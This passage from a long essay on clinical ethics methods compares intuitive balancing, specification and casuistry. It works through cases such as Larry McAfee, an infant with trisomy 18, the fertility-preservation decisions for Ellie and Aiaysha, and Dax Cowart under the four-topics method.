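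Tomlinson's example of Larry McAfee is more troubling. McAfee was paralyzed in all four limbs after an accident and could not breathe without a ventilator. He asked for permission to disconnect it and for sedatives so that he could die without distress. A Georgia court found that his right to refuse treatment outweighed the state's interest in preserving life, and Beauchamp and Childress strongly agreed. But in their next chapter they write that the case for overriding a patient's wishes for his own good grows stronger as the risk of irreversible harm increases. Tomlinson asks why this did not apply to McAfee, who stood to lose the rest of his life. One could answer that McAfee was competent and that the life was his, but that answer depends on how much those facts count against the irreversibility of death, which Beauchamp and Childress did not say.

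McAfee later changed his mind, after United Cerebral Palsy of Greater Birmingham and other disability groups offered him alternatives to the institutions where he had been living. His change of mind suggests that people began weighing his death against his autonomy before they had looked hard enough for other ways he could live, though it does not prove that the court weighed his right wrongly.

### Hidden reasons and prejudice

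Richardson objects that intuitive balancing is arbitrary and that it fails to meet the requirement of publicity, which is that people be able to see and examine the reasons for a decision. He points out that an ethics committee has not measured any quantity when it reports that "on balance" the benefits outweigh the burdens, though the wording suggests that it has. He calls such balancing "an excuse for laziness" and thinks this wording discourages people from stating the qualitative reasons they do have. Without those reasons, a family who receives the committee's report cannot tell what to dispute.

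The bioethicist Robert Veatch, who prefers to rank some principles above others, suspects that the hidden reasons may be bad ones. He writes that one could see a balancing theory as "an elaborate rationale for letting preconceived prejudices rise to the surface". Suppose a doctor has never examined his belief that people with severe intellectual disabilities have little to live for. He could conclude that the burdens of surgery outweigh its benefits for the girl with trisomy 18, and his note in her chart might look the same as one written by a colleague who had thought carefully about her pain.

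These objections are convincing against unexplained weighing, but less convincing as arguments for replacing balancing with another method. DeMarco and Ford reply that people who specify norms usually balance considerations in the process. In 1990 Richardson discussed a person deciding whether to use disposable diapers despite the environmental damage. According to DeMarco and Ford, Richardson weighs considerations against one another to decide which norms apply. They make the same point about casuistry. The prejudiced doctor could also write his prejudice into a specified norm, for instance by deciding which infants "would be better off dead".

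Richardson does accept some balancing. He calls it contextual when a single principle requires it, as when nonmaleficence requires a surgeon to compare the harm of an operation with its benefits. He objects to global balancing, in which a person weighs whole principles or rules against one another. He directs this objection at Gert, Culver and Clouser, who hold that all moral rules concern harm but recognize very different kinds of harm. Richardson argues that if these harms have no common scale, people who claim to weigh them are really using intuition.

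DeMarco and Ford answer that contextual balancing has the same problem. A neurologist considering deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in a patient's brain, may have to compare a risk of death with changes in behavior, loss of physical function and the cost of the operation. No single scale measures all of these either, yet she cannot apply nonmaleficence without comparing them. This seems a good reply to Richardson's distinction, but it does not show that either kind of balancing is free of arbitrariness.

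DeMarco and Ford's better argument is that openly stated weights improve the discussion. If the staff write that they will follow the parents' wishes because surgery would be painful and the girl has only a 10% chance of living a year, a nurse can question the figure, or accept it and argue that even a few months at home are worth the pain. The staff can also admit that the decision was close, which makes it easier for those who disagreed to respect it. DeMarco and Ford still think intuitive balancing can make sense when the values are nearly equal, provided that people say openly that they are relying on it. If the risks and benefits of an operation are close, for example, the patient's own wish may decide the matter even when his capacity to make decisions is in doubt.

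Richardson could reply that once people have stated their reasons, they may as well put them into a more specific norm. This would be sensible for recurring cases, but risks and benefits vary by degrees. The reasons that settle the case of an infant with a 10% chance of surviving may not settle the case of one with a 30% chance. Staff who balance principles can respond to the difference without rewriting a rule.

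### Ellie and Aiaysha

Clinical ethicists often balance principles without stating the weights they give them. In *The practice of balancing in clinical ethics case consultation*, McDougall, Shadbolt and Gillam examined how they did this themselves, using examples that are composites of many real consultations about young children with cancer. Cancer treatment can damage a girl's fertility, so before it begins a surgeon can remove and store ovarian tissue in the hope that she will be able to have genetic children as an adult. The procedure is experimental for children who have not reached puberty, and there are no data for calculating how much it improves their chances.

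Ellie is three and has brain cancer. She has an 80% chance of surviving into adulthood, but her treatment is very likely to harm her fertility. Aiaysha is six and has a rare lung cancer that has started growing again. For each girl, the team asked whether it would be ethical to offer the procedure when so little evidence supports it.

| | Ellie | Aiaysha |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier treatment that could harm the ovaries | None | Chemotherapy two years ago, and a first dose of a stronger course last week |
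| Chance of obtaining healthy tissue | High | Lower, because of possible damage |
| Surgery and anesthetic | During an anesthetic she needs anyway, which would last somewhat longer | A separate operation that her cancer treatment does not require |
| Bleeding | No special risk described | A condition that makes her bleed more easily and could slow healing |
| Distress | No additional trip to the operating room | Surgery frightens her, though staff have managed her anxiety well before |
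| Parents | Considering the procedure | Interested, but only if her doctors think it is a good idea |
| Team's conclusion | Offering it is justifiable | Recommended against offering it |

The team thought Ellie stood to gain little, since the procedure would help her only if scientists learned how to use such tissue. They also thought the burdens were low, and judged that the benefit justified them. Aiaysha's burdens were greater than Ellie's but still not high, and her possible benefit was smaller but not zero. The team judged that her burdens outweighed the benefit.

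All the medical differences in the table favor offering the procedure to Ellie, so anyone who thought it right for Aiaysha and wrong for Ellie would have a lot to explain. But the same facts are compatible with offering it to both girls, or to neither. A doctor who cares a great deal about keeping a child's options open might accept an extra operation for Aiaysha. Another might think it wrong to subject even Ellie to a longer anesthetic for an unproven benefit. Nothing in the table shows why the team should have treated the two girls differently.

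McDougall and colleagues recognize this and ask how exactly they got from the benefits and burdens to the conclusion, and what justified it. They write that the final comparison seemed to be an intuitive judgment that the group shared, "opaque in some significant way". By "intuitive" they mean a gut feeling, which is narrower than the sense used here, but the judgment was probably intuitive in both senses.

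### Four ways to explain the weighing

McDougall and colleagues place intuitive and deliberative balancing at opposite ends of a spectrum, according to how fully people state their reasons, and urge ethicists to move as far as they can toward the deliberative end. Their argument is close to Richardson's demand for publicity. Doctors have to carry out the plan that a consultation produces, and families have to accept it, so both should be able to understand and question it. Ethicists should try to explain why one consideration is more important than another, instead of just saying that it is important. McDougall and colleagues suggest four strategies for doing this.

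One way to weigh conflicting principles is to use intuitions as a starting point. Each member of a committee might give a score out of ten to the increased chance of genetic parenthood, the risk of the anesthetic and the child's own wish not to have the procedure. These considerations are incommensurable, meaning they have no common unit of measurement, and McDougall and colleagues stress that the scores do not correspond to any objective scale. The scores help the committee find where its members' intuitions differ, but they don't show which intuitions are right. If everyone rates the chance of parenthood above the risk of the anesthetic but members disagree about how much the child's reluctance matters, they know to discuss the reluctance.

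(A lack of common units does not make comparison impossible. There is no unit for both a life and a few minutes of discomfort, but hardly anyone hesitates to say which matters more. The difficulty arises when neither consideration is so plainly the greater.)

Drilling down means asking what lies behind the words on the list, such as what makes fertility valuable. If its value is a genetic connection to one's children, only something like the stored tissue will preserve it, but if its value is raising children, Ellie might adopt. There are also factual questions, such as how likely, serious and reversible each harm is, and whether adults who survived childhood cancer care about having genetic children. The answers could change a committee's mind. McDougall and colleagues admit, however, that people disagree deeply about what makes a life good, and that this strategy may reveal those disagreements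 without resolving them.

In pairwise comparison, ethicists weigh each benefit against each burden. Ellie has two possible benefits, an improved chance of genetic parenthood and the knowledge, later in life, that the adults around her tried to keep it possible. The four burdens are possible damage to the function of her ovaries, a longer anesthetic, surgical risks such as infection, and minor discomfort afterward, which makes eight comparisons. The easiest is between the improved chance of parenthood and the possible damage to her ovaries, because both matter for their effect on her chance of having a child. The team need only ask whether the operation would raise or lower that chance overall, although without data they can only estimate the answer.

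The other comparisons are between unlike things, and each still takes judgment. The team must also ask whether a benefit that outweighs each burden separately outweighs them all together. That may have been the hard part for Aiaysha, since someone might accept any one of an extra operation, a risk of bleeding or a frightening day in the hospital for the sake of her fertility, but not all three. Even so, going through the pairs shows what the verdict depends on. Ellie's depends mainly on the chance of genetic parenthood, so new evidence about whether the procedure works could easily change the recommendation.

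McDougall and colleagues also recommend deliberating in a group, preferably one that includes several professions. A doctor who has to defend her view to a nurse and a social worker must put her reasons into words, and may notice a bias she would have missed alone. This is a sensible precaution against the prejudice that worries Veatch. But a group already discussed Ellie and Aiaysha, and the last step remained opaque because everybody had much the same intuition and colleagues are most likely to ask for reasons when they disagree.

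With any of the four strategies, people may decide by gut feeling and look for reasons afterward. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge this, and the only protection they offer is to be aware of the danger and willing to change one's mind. They also want committees to record their reasons, because even an excellent discussion doesn't help a family who never learns what was said. Written reasons would at least let the family challenge the decision, even if the committee thought of those reasons after deciding.

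### Whether a theory of the good would supply the weights

Matthew Shea argues in *Principlism's Balancing Act* that balancing, like specification, needs an account of what is good for people. In *Forty Years of the Four Principles* (2020), he summarizes his view that one principle overrides another because of the goods and evils at stake. On this view, a physician who must choose between saving a life and a trip to the library should stay at the hospital because the life is the greater good. Shea finds that several of Beauchamp and Childress's own arguments about conflicts depend on disputable assumptions about what is good or bad for people.

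An account of well-being would help a committee that is drilling down, just as it would help the girl's doctors interpret "better off dead". If having children is good in itself, for example, Ellie's chance to have them matters even if she would be content without them. If only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, that chance counts only if it would make someone's life happier.

Whether the account would also determine how much each thing weighs depends on the kind of account. If only pleasure and pain matter, Aiaysha's fear of surgery and her later happiness as a parent can in principle be measured on the same scale. But the team could only estimate how much happiness, if any, a six-year-old will get from a genetic child thirty years from now, and other people would reject the theory anyway. A theory with several basic goods, such as parenthood, freedom from pain and self-determination,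 is easier to accept but leaves the team comparing unlike things again.

Some people would say that respect for autonomy required doctors to honor McAfee's refusal even if a longer life would have been better for him. If they are right, the strength of his claim did not come from the goods at stake, so a theory of those goods cannot measure it. Shea could count self-determination as one of the goods, but he would then have to say how much weight it has compared with continued life.

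Shea does not expect the theory to replace judgment. He agrees with Beauchamp and Childress that weighing principles well takes certain virtues, and he connects practical wisdom with an understanding of what is good for people. This is plausible, since a doctor who understands what parenthood means to people will probably weigh Ellie's chance of becoming a parent better than one who does not. DeGrazia and Millum, whose theory does make well-being a fundamental value, also leave the weighing to the people deciding. According to *Outline of the Dual Value Theory*, many hard questions in bioethics set well-being against respect for rights holders, and how to balance the two has to be worked out through reflective equilibrium in particular cases.

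## Choosing and comparing paradigm cases

Casuists think that trying to weigh principles in general makes the task harder than it needs to be. How much a patient's consent matters depends on what somebody wants to do to her, and comparing her case with a clear one may be easier than saying how much weight consent has. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived this way of arguing in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), a history and defense of the method. Casuists must still decide which settled case the present one most resembles, which is the step Davis identified.

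### From clear cases to doubtful ones

According to *Ethical issues in epidemiologic research and public health practice*, once the casuist has described the circumstances and listed the maxims, she must decide which maxim governs the case. Maxims can conflict, as "tell the truth" and "be compassionate" sometimes do when a patient is dying. Next, she arranges similar cases in a series. It begins with a paradigm to which a maxim plainly applies and moves, through small changes in the circumstances, to cases about which people are less sure. She then places the present case in the series and argues by analogy from the clearer cases.

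Jonsen gave these parts technical names in *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics* (1991). Morphology is the structure of the case, taxonomy is its place among similar cases, and kinetics is the way one case "imparts a kind of moral movement" to others. The series of cases can change, because unprecedented circumstances can turn a marginal case into a new paradigm.

Arras gives an example of such an argument in *Principles and Particularity* (1994). The medical director of a nursing home wants to study why patients with Alzheimer's disease refuse to eat, and how to treat them. The patients cannot give informed consent. In research ethics, the paradigm of wrongdoing is what Nazi doctors did to prisoners, including lethal experiments on hypothermia. Someone might conclude from this paradigm that researchers always need the subject's free and informed consent.

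A casuist would first compare the details of the two cases. The Nazi doctors exposed members of enslaved ethnic groups, who were awaiting execution, to lethal cold in death camps. The director would study patients with a disease by filming them eating in a regulated nursing home with a competent review board. The patients would have lost the capacity to decide, but their families would have agreed and an ethics committee would oversee the work. Arras thinks the study might be so far from the paradigm that the director could go ahead without the patients' consent.

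The conclusion is plausible, but it depends on which case the series starts with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another paradigm in research ethics, the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. Someone who starts there will want to know whether the director chose his patients because they were easy to use and unlikely to object. Almost any study looks acceptable compared with a death camp, so that question hardly arises when the series starts with one.

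### Agreement on the National Commission

Toulmin's confidence in cases came partly from watching the National Commission, which the US Congress had set up to advise on the ethics of research on human subjects. He worked with it in the mid-1970s. Jonsen was one of its eleven members, of whom five were scientists and six were lawyers, theologians and other nonscientists. Toulmin recalls in *Equity and Principles* (1982) that one observer expected to see "matters of eternal principle decided by a six to five vote".

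As long as the commissioners took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer ones, they came close to agreement on almost everything, including details like the consent procedures for research on five-year-olds. When they explained their reasons, the Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and the humanists to humanist ones. Toulmin inferred that they were surer of their recommendations than of the principles that supposedly supported them. He thought the commissioners' principles mainly served to connect the recommendations with their other beliefs.

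This is good evidence that people with different outlooks can settle practical questions without first agreeing on a theory, which is encouraging for ethics committees working to a deadline. It is weaker evidence that they can do without principles, because the commission also produced the Belmont Report, a statement of general principles for research. Spicer, in *Introduction* (1995), notes that it discussed three of the four principles that Beauchamp and Childress later made famous, all but nonmaleficence. So the commissioners could agree on some general principles as well as on cases, while disagreeing about the theory underlying both. A principlist can therefore claim their success as easily as a casuist can.

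Their agreement also does not show that they were right. Eleven educated adults may share a blind spot about prisoners or small children, who were among the people the recommendations concerned. And people who agree for different reasons may disagree about the next case.

Toulmin's own discussion of abortion illustrates this last difficulty. He thought the public debate was deadlocked because one side asserted an embryo's unqualified right to life and the other a woman's unqualified right to choose. He preferred the approach of Thomas Aquinas and the older common law, in which the balance of considerations changes as a pregnancy advances. But someone who believes an embryo has the same right to life as a newborn will deny that an early abortion differs in any important way from a late one. Moving from principles to cases does not remove this disagreement, because people then disagree about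 which cases are alike.

Toulmin also describes early Rome, where priests called pontiffs settled disputes without citing rules or even giving reasons. Rome was then a small community with a common tradition, and its citizens trusted the pontiffs. As the city grew, it needed junior judges whom people trusted less, and law schools needed something to teach, so Roman lawyers began to formulate rules. Toulmin concedes that modern societies have more in common with imperial Rome than with the early city. A modern hospital is in the same position, since parents who have just met the ethicist have no particular reason to trust her sense of which cases are alike and can fairly ask her to explain it.

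### Strong's two paradigms

Jonsen's casuist compares a case with one paradigm and a series of cases leading away from it. Carson Strong prefers to use at least two paradigms, so that each action open to the staff has a paradigm that supports it. According to DeMarco and Ford's *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation*, Strong identifies the main conflicting values and the available actions, considers the morally relevant ways in which cases of this kind can differ, and then looks, for each action, for a paradigm in which those features would justify it.

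For the girl with trisomy 18, the choice is between operating against her parents' wishes and stopping treatment as they ask. Strong's paradigm for operating is an infant with Klinefelter's syndrome, in which a boy has an extra X chromosome. His paradigm for stopping treatment is an infant with anencephaly. All three infants have a blocked esophagus.

| | Klinefelter's syndrome | Trisomy 18 | Anencephaly |
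|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Very likely | 10% chance of surviving the first year | Early death almost certain |
| Mental development | IQ 10 to 15 points lower than it would otherwise be, and probably some behavioral problems | Severe deficits | No prospect of conscious life |
| If the parents refuse surgery | Operate anyway | In dispute | Accept the refusal |

Strong concludes that the girl is closer to the infant with anencephaly, mainly because her mental deficits will be severe and she will probably die young. On his view, what is justifiable in the closer paradigm is also justifiable in her case, so the staff may do as her parents ask.

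A colleague could accept every medical fact in the table and still reject this conclusion, because Strong has made four separate judgments:

- which cases belong in the comparison
- whether people really agree on the verdicts in those cases
- which features of the infants are morally relevant
- which paradigm is closer when one takes all the relevant features together

### Which cases to compare

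Strong's paradigms are far apart, with many possible cases between them. DeMarco and Ford point out that another case, with a different verdict, might be closer to the case at hand than either paradigm. Suppose the staff add an infant with Down syndrome and a blocked esophagus, on whom nearly every surgeon would now operate. The paradigms for treatment then include a child with a considerable intellectual disability, who is closer to the girl with trisomy 18 than a child with Klinefelter's syndrome is. Adding this case brings the girl closer to the paradigms for treatment without any change in her own condition.

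The philosopher Loretta Kopelman argued in 1994 that bias can enter whenever people describe, select and compare cases. They must rely on general views about what is important to pick out the important features, and some of those views are biased. The doctor who has never examined his belief that severely disabled people have little to live for would probably think of anencephaly first when he hears about the girl, and might not think of Down syndrome at all. Strong's requirement of a paradigm on each side gives some protection because it prevents the doctor from presenting only cases in which treatment stopped. But he can still choose an undemanding case for the other side.

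Legal scholars have a similar worry about making rules from particular disputes. Frederick Schauer questions the common assumption that judges make better law when they have a real case before them, and suggests that concrete cases may distort judgment more often than they clarify it. A vivid case can dominate a discussion even when it is unusual. An ethicist who recently watched a newborn suffer through several failed operations may give that case more importance than those of a dozen other infants who recovered.

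People can also go wrong before they compare anything, by misdescribing the case. Arras complains that the cases in early bioethics were only a few paragraphs long and that health professionals had usually written them, so readers learned the diagnosis but seldom what the illness meant to the patient. He cites Robert Burt's interpretation of a badly burned man who insisted that he wanted to die. Burt suggested that the man might have been asking whether the people around him still cared about him. If he was stating a decision, his case resembles that of any competent patient who refuses treatment. If he was asking for reassurance, it does not, and doctors who simply complied would have made a terrible mistake. (Burt's reading is controversial, and it would be dangerous to treat every refusal as a disguised question.)

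Experience with similar cases can make this kind of mistake more likely. *Phenomenology, Saudi Arabia, and an argument for the standardization of clinical ethics* reports the complaint that consultants sometimes decide a patient will be "a futility case" before they have met him. The philosopher Richard Zaner objected to Jonsen's method for this reason. He wanted ethicists to ask questions that help people reach their own decisions, and he thought an ethicist busy classifying a case would talk too much and listen too little. Zaner is right that having a ready set of categories makes it tempting to stop asking questions, though a careful casuist would agree that she needs to listen first, since she cannot compare circumstances she has not discovered.

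### Settled verdicts and legal precedent

Many of the best-known paradigms in bioethics are court cases, and casuists often compare their method with the common law. Arras notes that a clinical ethicist might describe a patient as "a Cruzan-type case", except that the question is about antibiotics rather than a feeding tube. Nancy Cruzan was a young woman in a persistent vegetative state whose parents wanted doctors to remove her feeding tube, and the US Supreme Court ruled on her case in 1990.

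The comparison with law makes casuistry look somewhat stronger than it is. In law, authority determines which earlier decisions count. A five-to-four decision still binds lower courts, and a lawyer who thinks it mistaken must deal with it. DeMarco and Ford argue that in ethics a verdict that barely won a majority has little force, because a paradigm gets its standing from people's agreement. They give the example of *Tarasoff*, in which a divided California court ruled in 1976 that a therapist may have to breach confidentiality when a patient makes a credible threat to kill someone. The ruling is law in California, but bioethicists still disagree about whether it was right, so a casuist cannot treat it as settled.

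Courts also have safeguards that an ethics consultation usually lacks. Lawyers for each side look for the precedents that favor their client, so inconvenient cases are harder to hide. An independent judge hears both sides, and the loser can often appeal. DeMarco and Ford contrast this with bioethics, where one or a few people propose the cases, "probably by making them up". A hospital could adopt some of these safeguards, for instance by asking one committee member to find the best paradigm for a view that nobody else on the committee holds.

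DeMarco and Ford also doubt that casuists will ever have enough agreed cases, since they might need thousands to cover clinical practice. That requirement seems too demanding, because a few firm verdicts can limit the acceptable answers to many other cases. The more serious difficulty is that agreement changes. In 1982 Indiana courts allowed the parents of a boy with Down syndrome, known as Baby Doe, to refuse surgery on his blocked esophagus, and he died. A doctor who thought at the time that the question was settled in the parents' favor would find few colleagues who agree today.

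Even where authority fixes the precedents and their outcomes, someone has to see that a precedent applies. *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* describes a traditional account in which a lawyer or judge "perceives a relevant similarity" between an earlier case and the present one, and then argues that the court should decide them in the same way. Cruzan's case could not settle whether antibiotics are relevantly similar to a feeding tube. A later court can settle that question with a ruling, which other courts will then follow. An ethics committee can make its own decision about antibiotics, but other committees have no duty to accept it.

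### What makes a similarity relevant

Any two patients are alike in countless ways. The girl with trisomy 18 and the boy with Klinefelter's syndrome both have an extra chromosome, and the infant with anencephaly typically does not. If the extra chromosome were the important feature, the staff would have to operate on the girl. Nobody thinks it is, but the cases themselves do not show which features matter.

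Arras makes this point against casuists who claim to need no principles. He thinks they must believe in a kind of "immaculate perception", in which people grasp what matters in a case without relying on any general ideas. He argues that a casuist needs norms of moral relevance, stated or unstated, to place a case in one series rather than another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, casuistry without such norms has nothing to steer it.

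Casuists disagree about the role of principles. Toulmin regards principles as reminders of what people have already decided and thinks they justify nothing. Jonsen came to give them a larger role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he defines a paradigm as a case to which a principle applies most clearly and powerfully, so the principle also indicates which similarities to look for.

Jonsen's position is easier to defend. Even if principles began as summaries of verdicts about cases, they can still guide later decisions. Arras calls them "repositories of congealed value judgments" and gives the example of confidentiality. A doctor who has learned from many cases that it is usually wrong to reveal patients' secrets has a reason to keep the next patient's secret, and can give that reason to a colleague who wants to reveal the secret.

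But accepting principles does not tell a casuist which similarities matter in a hard case. "Do no harm" directs attention to the girl's pain and prospects, but it does not settle whether her likely lack of language matters or only her capacity to enjoy things. Tomlinson, who also criticized balancing, complained in 1994 that casuistry achieves less than its defenders suppose and shares some of the weaknesses of principle-based methods, and he seems to be right on this point.

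A defender of casuistry can raise the same objection against principlism. Suppose a principlist says that operating on the girl falls under nonmaleficence because it would cause her pain for no good purpose. Arras could ask the principlist what justifies applying that principle to the operation. If she cites another principle, Kant's regress begins again, so at some point she has to recognize that a principle fits the facts without citing a further one. If it is reasonable for her to stop there, it should be reasonable for a casuist to recognize that two cases belong together. Neither needs a mysterious faculty for this, since people learn moral concepts from examples.

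This reply shows that casuists are no worse off than principlists, but not that either group is well off. In *Specification and other methods for determining morally relevant facts*, Rauprich supports the comparison by finding the same structure in Strong's method and in specification. A good moral education may explain why one nurse groups cases as she does, but a bad one would equally explain another nurse's groupings. To decide between them, people need a reason to trust one nurse's training over the other's, or a reason for the grouping itself.

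Sometimes the whole dispute is about which features of a case are relevant. *Ethical analysis in HTA of complex health interventions* mentions the controversy over cochlear implants for deaf children. Some people see the implant as a remedy for a medical condition, and others see it as a threat to sign language and the Deaf community. The first group might compare the implant with surgery to correct a child's failing sight, and the second might compare it with a school that forbids children to speak their parents' language. Both comparisons are apt in some respects, and anyone who already judges one to be better has more or less decided what to think about implants.

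### Whether the paradigms do any work

DeMarco and Ford make the more radical objection that the paradigms are unnecessary. Strong argues that the girl is closer to the infant with anencephaly because she will probably not survive long and will have severe mental deficits. But these would be reasons to accept her parents' refusal even if nobody had ever heard of anencephaly. If the reasons justify the decision, the paradigm adds at most an instructive example. If the staff instead decide by finding the closer case, they ignore the details that distinguish the girl from both infants and made her case hard.

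Strong's argument does depend on his reasons, but people can use the paradigms to test a reason. Suppose a doctor says that parents may refuse surgery whenever a child will have mental deficits. The boy with Klinefelter's syndrome shows that this is too broad, since almost nobody would let him die over a deficit of 10 or 15 IQ points. Suppose another doctor says that surgeons must always prolong an infant's life. The infant with anencephaly is a strong counterexample. Someone who considers both cases learns that a severe enough condition can justify stopping treatment and that a mild one cannot. They may be much surer of this than of any general statement about how severity and survival combine.

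DeMarco and Ford concede part of this. They call case presentations indispensable because studying cases carefully reveals the considerations that people must balance. In a seminar for doctors training in high-risk obstetrics, they would discuss several conditions, including trisomy 18 and Klinefelter's syndrome, and vary the family's wishes and the specialists' advice. They would present these cases as practice in weighing such considerations, not as standards to compare a patient's case against. These uses differ, but a doctor who remembers the seminar will probably use the cases in both ways.

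Paradigms help least with cases that fall well between them, as the girl's does. She is much closer to the infant with anencephaly in her chance of surviving the year, but she may be closer to the other infant in awareness. She will have severe deficits, but she can probably feel pain and comfort and may come to know her parents, while an infant with anencephaly has no prospect of either. Which infant she is closer to overall depends on whether survival or awareness matters more, and neither paradigm can settle that. The staff have to weigh the two, just as they would when balancing principles.

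Strong's rule has another gap, because a case can be closer to one paradigm than to another and still be too far from both for either verdict to apply. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of casuistry, people who have found the closer paradigm should therefore also ask whether it fits closely enough to give them confidence. DeMarco and Ford think neither paradigm fits the girl's case well enough. Strong could answer that the staff have to do something, and that the closer paradigm is a better guide than none. That may be true, but the staff should be much less confident about the girl than about either of the other infants.

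### Trisomy 18 after 2000

Strong published his comparison in 2000, when doctors commonly regarded trisomy 18 as fatal. According to *Survival in infants with trisomy 18, palliative care and ethical reflections* (2026), the American Academy of Pediatrics advised doctors around that time to consider withholding resuscitation from newborns with a confirmed diagnosis. More of these infants now receive treatment, and more live past their first birthday. The same article gives the proportion who may live that long as 3% to 25%. *She was finally mine* (2024), a review of research on families' experiences, gives 5% to 10%. Strong's figure of 10% is within both ranges.

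The wide range partly reflects differences in treatment. *A Long-Term Survivor of Trisomy 18* (2024) cites a study in which 25% of infants whose doctors offered heart surgery were alive at twelve months, compared with 9% of those treated conservatively. Surgery may not explain the whole difference, because surgeons tend to choose infants who are likely to survive an operation. *Closure of ventricular septal defect in children with trisomy 18* (2025), a study of surgery to repair a hole between the lower chambers of the heart, acknowledges that the hospital selected its few patients cautiously and that the study did not compare them with children who had no surgery. Even successful heart surgery does not fix a child's other problems. At the hospital in Türkiye that *Trisomy 18 and Trisomy 13* (2026) describes, conditions unrelated to the heart ultimately limited survival after heart surgery.

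The diagnosis also covers children who differ considerably. *Long-Term Survival Among Children With Trisomy 13 and Trisomy 18* (2025) followed infants born in Texas between 1999 and 2008. Of the 503 with trisomy 18, 32 had a mosaic or partial form, in which only some cells carry the extra chromosome or only part of it is present. A casuist who places "infants with trisomy 18" at a single point in her series will misplace some of them.

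Professional guidance has changed too. In *Guidance for Caring for Infants and Children*, a clinical report for the American Academy of Pediatrics, Pyle, George and colleagues (2025) write that doctors used to describe trisomy 18 as uniformly lethal, but several studies have since found better outcomes when children receive treatments such as heart surgery. They recommend discussing the risks and benefits with parents who may want these treatments. SOFT, an organization for families of children with the condition, welcomed the report and quotes its statement that the diagnosis alone gives no ethical justification for treating these children differently. The report does not require doctors to operate on every child. The Academy's summary for parents, *Caring for Newborns with Trisomy 13 and 18* (2025), includes comfort care among the options, and Pyle and colleagues still describe the neurodevelopmental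 impairment as universally severe.

These findings affect Strong's comparison even though his 10% remains a reasonable estimate. An infant with anencephaly will die soon whatever doctors do, but an infant with trisomy 18 may die soon partly because doctors have decided not to treat her. If the low survival rate comes from hospitals that rarely operated, citing it as a reason not to operate is circular. The staff need to know how likely this girl is to survive if surgeons operate on her heart and esophagus. If her heart defects are beyond repair, Strong's comparison is about as good as it was in 2000. If surgeons could repair them and give her a 25% chance of living a year, her case resembles anencephaly less, though her chances would still be far below those of the boy with Klinefelter's syndrome.

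Her parents' options also depend on where she is born. Families at the Turkish hospital have no legal authority to ask doctors to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, so doctors there could not act on the verdict in Strong's anencephaly case even if they agreed with it. In the United States, where the 2025 guidance allows both surgery and comfort care, the staff would have to find out what each could offer the girl before deciding which infant she resembled. Two doctors who agreed with Strong about the 10% case might well disagree about the 25% one, because the new figure does not determine how large a chance of another year justifies the operations.

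## Where clinical ethics procedures leave room for judgment

Hospital staff who face a hard case usually follow a short list of steps that ends in a recommendation, rather than working directly from a book about principlism or casuistry. One example is *A Process for Resolving Ethical Dilemmas*, from the American hospital system UnityPoint Health. Its users gather the medical facts, the patient's preferences and the family's views. They then balance the four principles, "determining which one(s) outweighs the others in a particular situation". This step assumes that staff already know how to weigh the principles, which is much of what they would need the procedure for.

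McDougall and colleagues, who could not fully explain their own verdicts about Ellie and Aiaysha, found similar instructions in three published models. Users of the Zurich model for pediatric ethics are supposed to "balance" the benefit and burden of each option. Advocates of moral case deliberation tell professionals to "weigh" values and norms, and the 2015 edition of the four-topics handbook recommends both weighing and balancing. None of the three meaningfully explains how to do this. McDougall and colleagues consider an algorithm neither achievable nor desirable. But one can still look for the exact step at which each procedure stops guiding its users, which is not always the weighing.

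### The four-topics method

Albert Jonsen, the casuist, devised the four-topics method with Mark Siegler and William Winslade, and they first published it in 1982. In *Introduction to Clinical Ethics, 4th edition* (1998), they compare it to the way medical students learn to present a patient. A student gives the history, the examination and the laboratory results in a fixed order, even if some of them turn out not to matter. Clinicians with an ethical problem likewise go through four topics before they start to debate.

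Jonsen and colleagues illustrate the topics with the case of Dax Cowart, who was burned in a propane explosion in 1973, when he was 25. Robert Burt interpreted Cowart's wish to die as a possible plea for reassurance.

- **Medical indications:** the diagnosis, the prognosis and what treatment could achieve. Cowart had severe burns over 65% of his body. His chance of surviving was about 20% after emergency treatment and almost 100% after six months of intensive care, but he would almost certainly have died if doctors had stopped.
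- **Patient preferences:** what the patient wants, and whether he understands his situation and can decide. Cowart repeatedly asked doctors to let him die. They assumed at first that he could not make this decision and relied on his mother's consent, but a psychiatric consultation later found that he could.
- **Quality of life:** how the patient lived before and how he would live after treatment. Cowart had been an athletic former pilot. He left the hospital blind, badly scarred and with little use of his hands.
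- **Contextual features:** family, law, money and institutions. Cowart's mother opposed stopping treatment for religious reasons, and it was unclear at the time whether the law allowed it.

The four topics are not ranked by importance. Clinicians who have reviewed all four can see that Cowart's refusal conflicted with an excellent chance of survival, and they can no longer dismiss the refusal as confusion. They still have to decide which consideration should prevail. According to Jonsen and colleagues, a clinician with good ethical judgment understands how much each relevant principle matters in the case at hand. A clinician who is unsure about Cowart cannot use this description to reach a verdict.

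Clinicians also have to make judgments as they fill in the topics. Jonsen and colleagues call quality of life a "perilous" topic because it lets in bias and prejudice. A doctor who writes "poor quality of life" has already evaluated Cowart's future, perhaps differently than Cowart would.

In *The "four quadrants" approach to clinical ethics case analysis*, the philosopher Daniel Sokol (2008) tested the method on a case where the hardest question came under patient preferences. A man of 59 had a brain tumor that his doctors thought was malignant. They told him that surgery, radiation and chemotherapy would give him a 10% to 60% chance of living five years. He consistently refused surgery and then fell into a coma. A new scan suggested a different, usually benign tumor, which would give him a 60% chance of living at least ten years after an operation. Surgery still carried a 5% to 10% risk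 of death or serious disability. His wife and son wanted the doctors to treat him.

Going through the topics led Sokol to ask whether the man's earlier refusal applied to this new situation. He concluded that it probably did not, because the operation now offered much more, and that the surgeon would be justified in operating. But the man had seen his sister-in-law's long illness after brain surgery and wanted to avoid the same fate, so a colleague might think the man was refusing any brain surgery, whatever the tumor. She could go through the same topics in the same order, agree with Sokol about every fact, and conclude that the surgeon should not operate. She and Sokol would disagree about what respect for autonomy requires here, even before weighing it against beneficence.

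Sokol admires the method, which he calls an "ethical stethoscope" that helps clinicians notice what is morally relevant. But he acknowledges that it does not include the judgment needed to settle the scope of a refusal. He suggests combining it with specification and balancing. That would help him and his colleague state their disagreement more precisely, but both still require judgment to settle the refusal's scope.

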